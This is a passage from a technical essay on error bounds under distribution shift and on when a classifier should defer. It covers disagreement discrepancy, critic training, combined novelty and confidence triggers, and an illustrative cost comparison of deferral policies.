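Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aimed for an upper limit on error instead of an estimate. The *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers is how often they disagree on new inputs minus how often they disagree on old ones. If one of them is the true rule, disagreement with it is error, so

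new error = old error + discrepancy with the true rule.

Nobody knows the true rule on the new inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the first on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. They assume that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. With *m* old inputs and *n* new ones, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

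new error ≤ old error + critic's discrepancy + √((*m* + 4*n*) ln(1/δ) / (2*mn*))

Suppose a classifier has 5% error on old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 14% of new ones, a discrepancy of 12 points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the error on new inputs is at most 20.4%.

The assumption is weaker than realizability because the true rule need not be in the critic's hypothesis set, as long as training can find some critic with at least as large a discrepancy as the true rule. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critics to linear classifiers on a trained network's features or outputs. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the old data implies a low error, then a low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule.

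Across 11 families of image data, the version based on the network's outputs gave a valid upper limit on the error in 99% of cases, though the limit differed from the true error by an average of 15 percentage points. The four competing methods predicted an error at least as high as the true one in only 12% to 30% of cases, and they overestimated accuracy most when the change was large. Rosenfeld and Garg also adjusted the competing methods to be more cautious, using all data sets but one to set the adjustment. On the withheld data set, the methods came close to the intended reliability but did not reach it.

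The bound held in only 75% of cases for networks trained in a way that made old and new inputs hard to tell apart by their features. A critic with a large discrepancy behaves differently on the two groups, so it can be used to tell them apart. Training that makes the groups harder to distinguish therefore also removes the critics that would have revealed an error.

The search for a critic can also miss the worst one. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that this can happen with Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss when there are three or more labels, even with unlimited data. The resulting limit is too tight and may be invalid. A corrected loss penalizes only the probability of the label that the critic must avoid. It matched or beat the original in almost 80% of 130 tests, but limits based on either loss still failed more often than guaranteed when δ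 was small. The correction also raised the Detectron monitor's AUROC for detecting a harmful change from 0.82 to 0.91 in a test with ten patients and five grades of heart disease.

### Using both triggers

None of these methods reliably detects an error that all the consulted hypotheses share, which is the main reason to keep a novelty detector as well. The simplest combination defers if either trigger fires. With the thresholds unchanged, it makes no more errors than either trigger alone, but it defers at least as often.

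Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested a similar combination, with one threshold for novelty and another for the classifier's confidence. The combination clearly helped when the new images were very different from the training images, but only marginally when they were similar. Their main measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so two scores can never do worse than one. A designer without labelled examples of the novel inputs could not choose thresholds as well. The measure also counts every accepted out-of-distribution image as an error, even when all data-consistent hypotheses agree on its label and the classifier labels it correctly.

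Adding feature distance to a confidence score may worsen results on familiar inputs. With 1,000 checked images and a 5% error target, Gogulapati found that using confidence alone led to 84.8% of ordinary test images being accepted, with an error rate of 2.05%. With the combined score, 80.6% were accepted, with an error rate of 2.21%. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) warn that simply reusing existing scores may be inadequate when a system must defer on both ambiguous and outlying inputs. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) proposes a score that does not need to distinguish between types of change.

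A second approach is to require stronger agreement for more novel inputs. In the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 10, a learner might require a disbelief index above 10% for numbers in that range and above 30% outside it. It would then defer on unfamiliar inputs where a fairly accurate rule disagrees with the consensus. But if the learner considers only cutoff rules, the number 100 has an index of 50%, so the learner would classify it even if the true rule is an interval that ends at 50. The designer could instead enlarge the hypothesis set for more novel inputs, using cutoff rules inside the range and interval rules outside it. The learner would then defer on 100 but still classify −50.

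The third approach accepts novelty only in attributes that varied during training without changing the label. Aldo enjoyed both a humid day and an otherwise identical day with normal humidity, so there is some evidence that humidity doesn't affect the label. The wind never varied, so a learner using this approach would defer on any day with a light wind. It would also defer on cloudy days, because its training data included no cloudy days and the one change of sky came with a change of label. It would answer on 16 of the 40 settled days.

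That lower coverage protects against some missing rules. If Aldo enjoys every day with a light wind, all six surviving hypotheses are wrong about a cold, rainy day with a light wind, but the learner now asks for the label. An attribute that doesn't affect the label over one range may still affect it beyond that range. Moderate changes in brightness may leave every label unchanged, for example, but near-darkness hides the animal. Changing two attributes together can also change the label even if changing either one alone does not.

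### An illustrative comparison

Consider 10,000 invented inputs in five groups:

- 8,000 are familiar and settled, with 8 errors if the system answers them all.
- 500 are familiar and disputed, with 100 errors.
- 1,000 are settled and unfamiliar only in attributes that seemed harmless in training, with 2 errors.
- 300 are settled and unfamiliar in other ways, with 15 errors.
- 200 are unfamiliar and disputed, with 80 errors.

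This example assumes that requiring stronger agreement prevents action on 300 of the 1,300 unfamiliar settled inputs, including 8 of the 17 that would lead to errors. The last two columns give the total loss, measured in questions.

| Policy (illustrative figures) | Deferrals | Errors | Cost if an error costs 200 questions | Cost if an error costs 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 205 | 41,000 | 2,050 |
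| Novelty detector | 1,500 | 108 | 23,100 | 2,580 |
| Unanimity rule | 700 | 25 | 5,700 | 950 |
| Stronger agreement for novel inputs | 1,000 | 17 | 4,400 | 1,170 |
| Defer if either trigger fires | 2,000 | 8 | 3,600 | 2,080 |
| Accept only harmless novelty | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,100 |

When one error is as bad as asking 200 questions, the rule that accepts only harmless novelty has the lowest total loss. It answers the third group, whose error rate is 0.2%, and defers on the fourth, whose error rate is 5%. When one error is as bad as asking 10 questions, the system should answer any group with an error rate below 10%. That includes both groups, so the plain unanimity rule has the lowest total loss.

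The first of these results depends on the error rate in the third group. At 0.5%, accepting harmless novelty and deferring whenever either trigger fires both cost 3,600. At 2%, accepting harmless novelty costs 6,600, while the cost of deferring stays the same. A designer would need about 600 error-free checks from this group to show that its error rate is below 0.5%. Even if the true rate were 0.2%, the first 600 checks would have only a 30% chance of being error-free.
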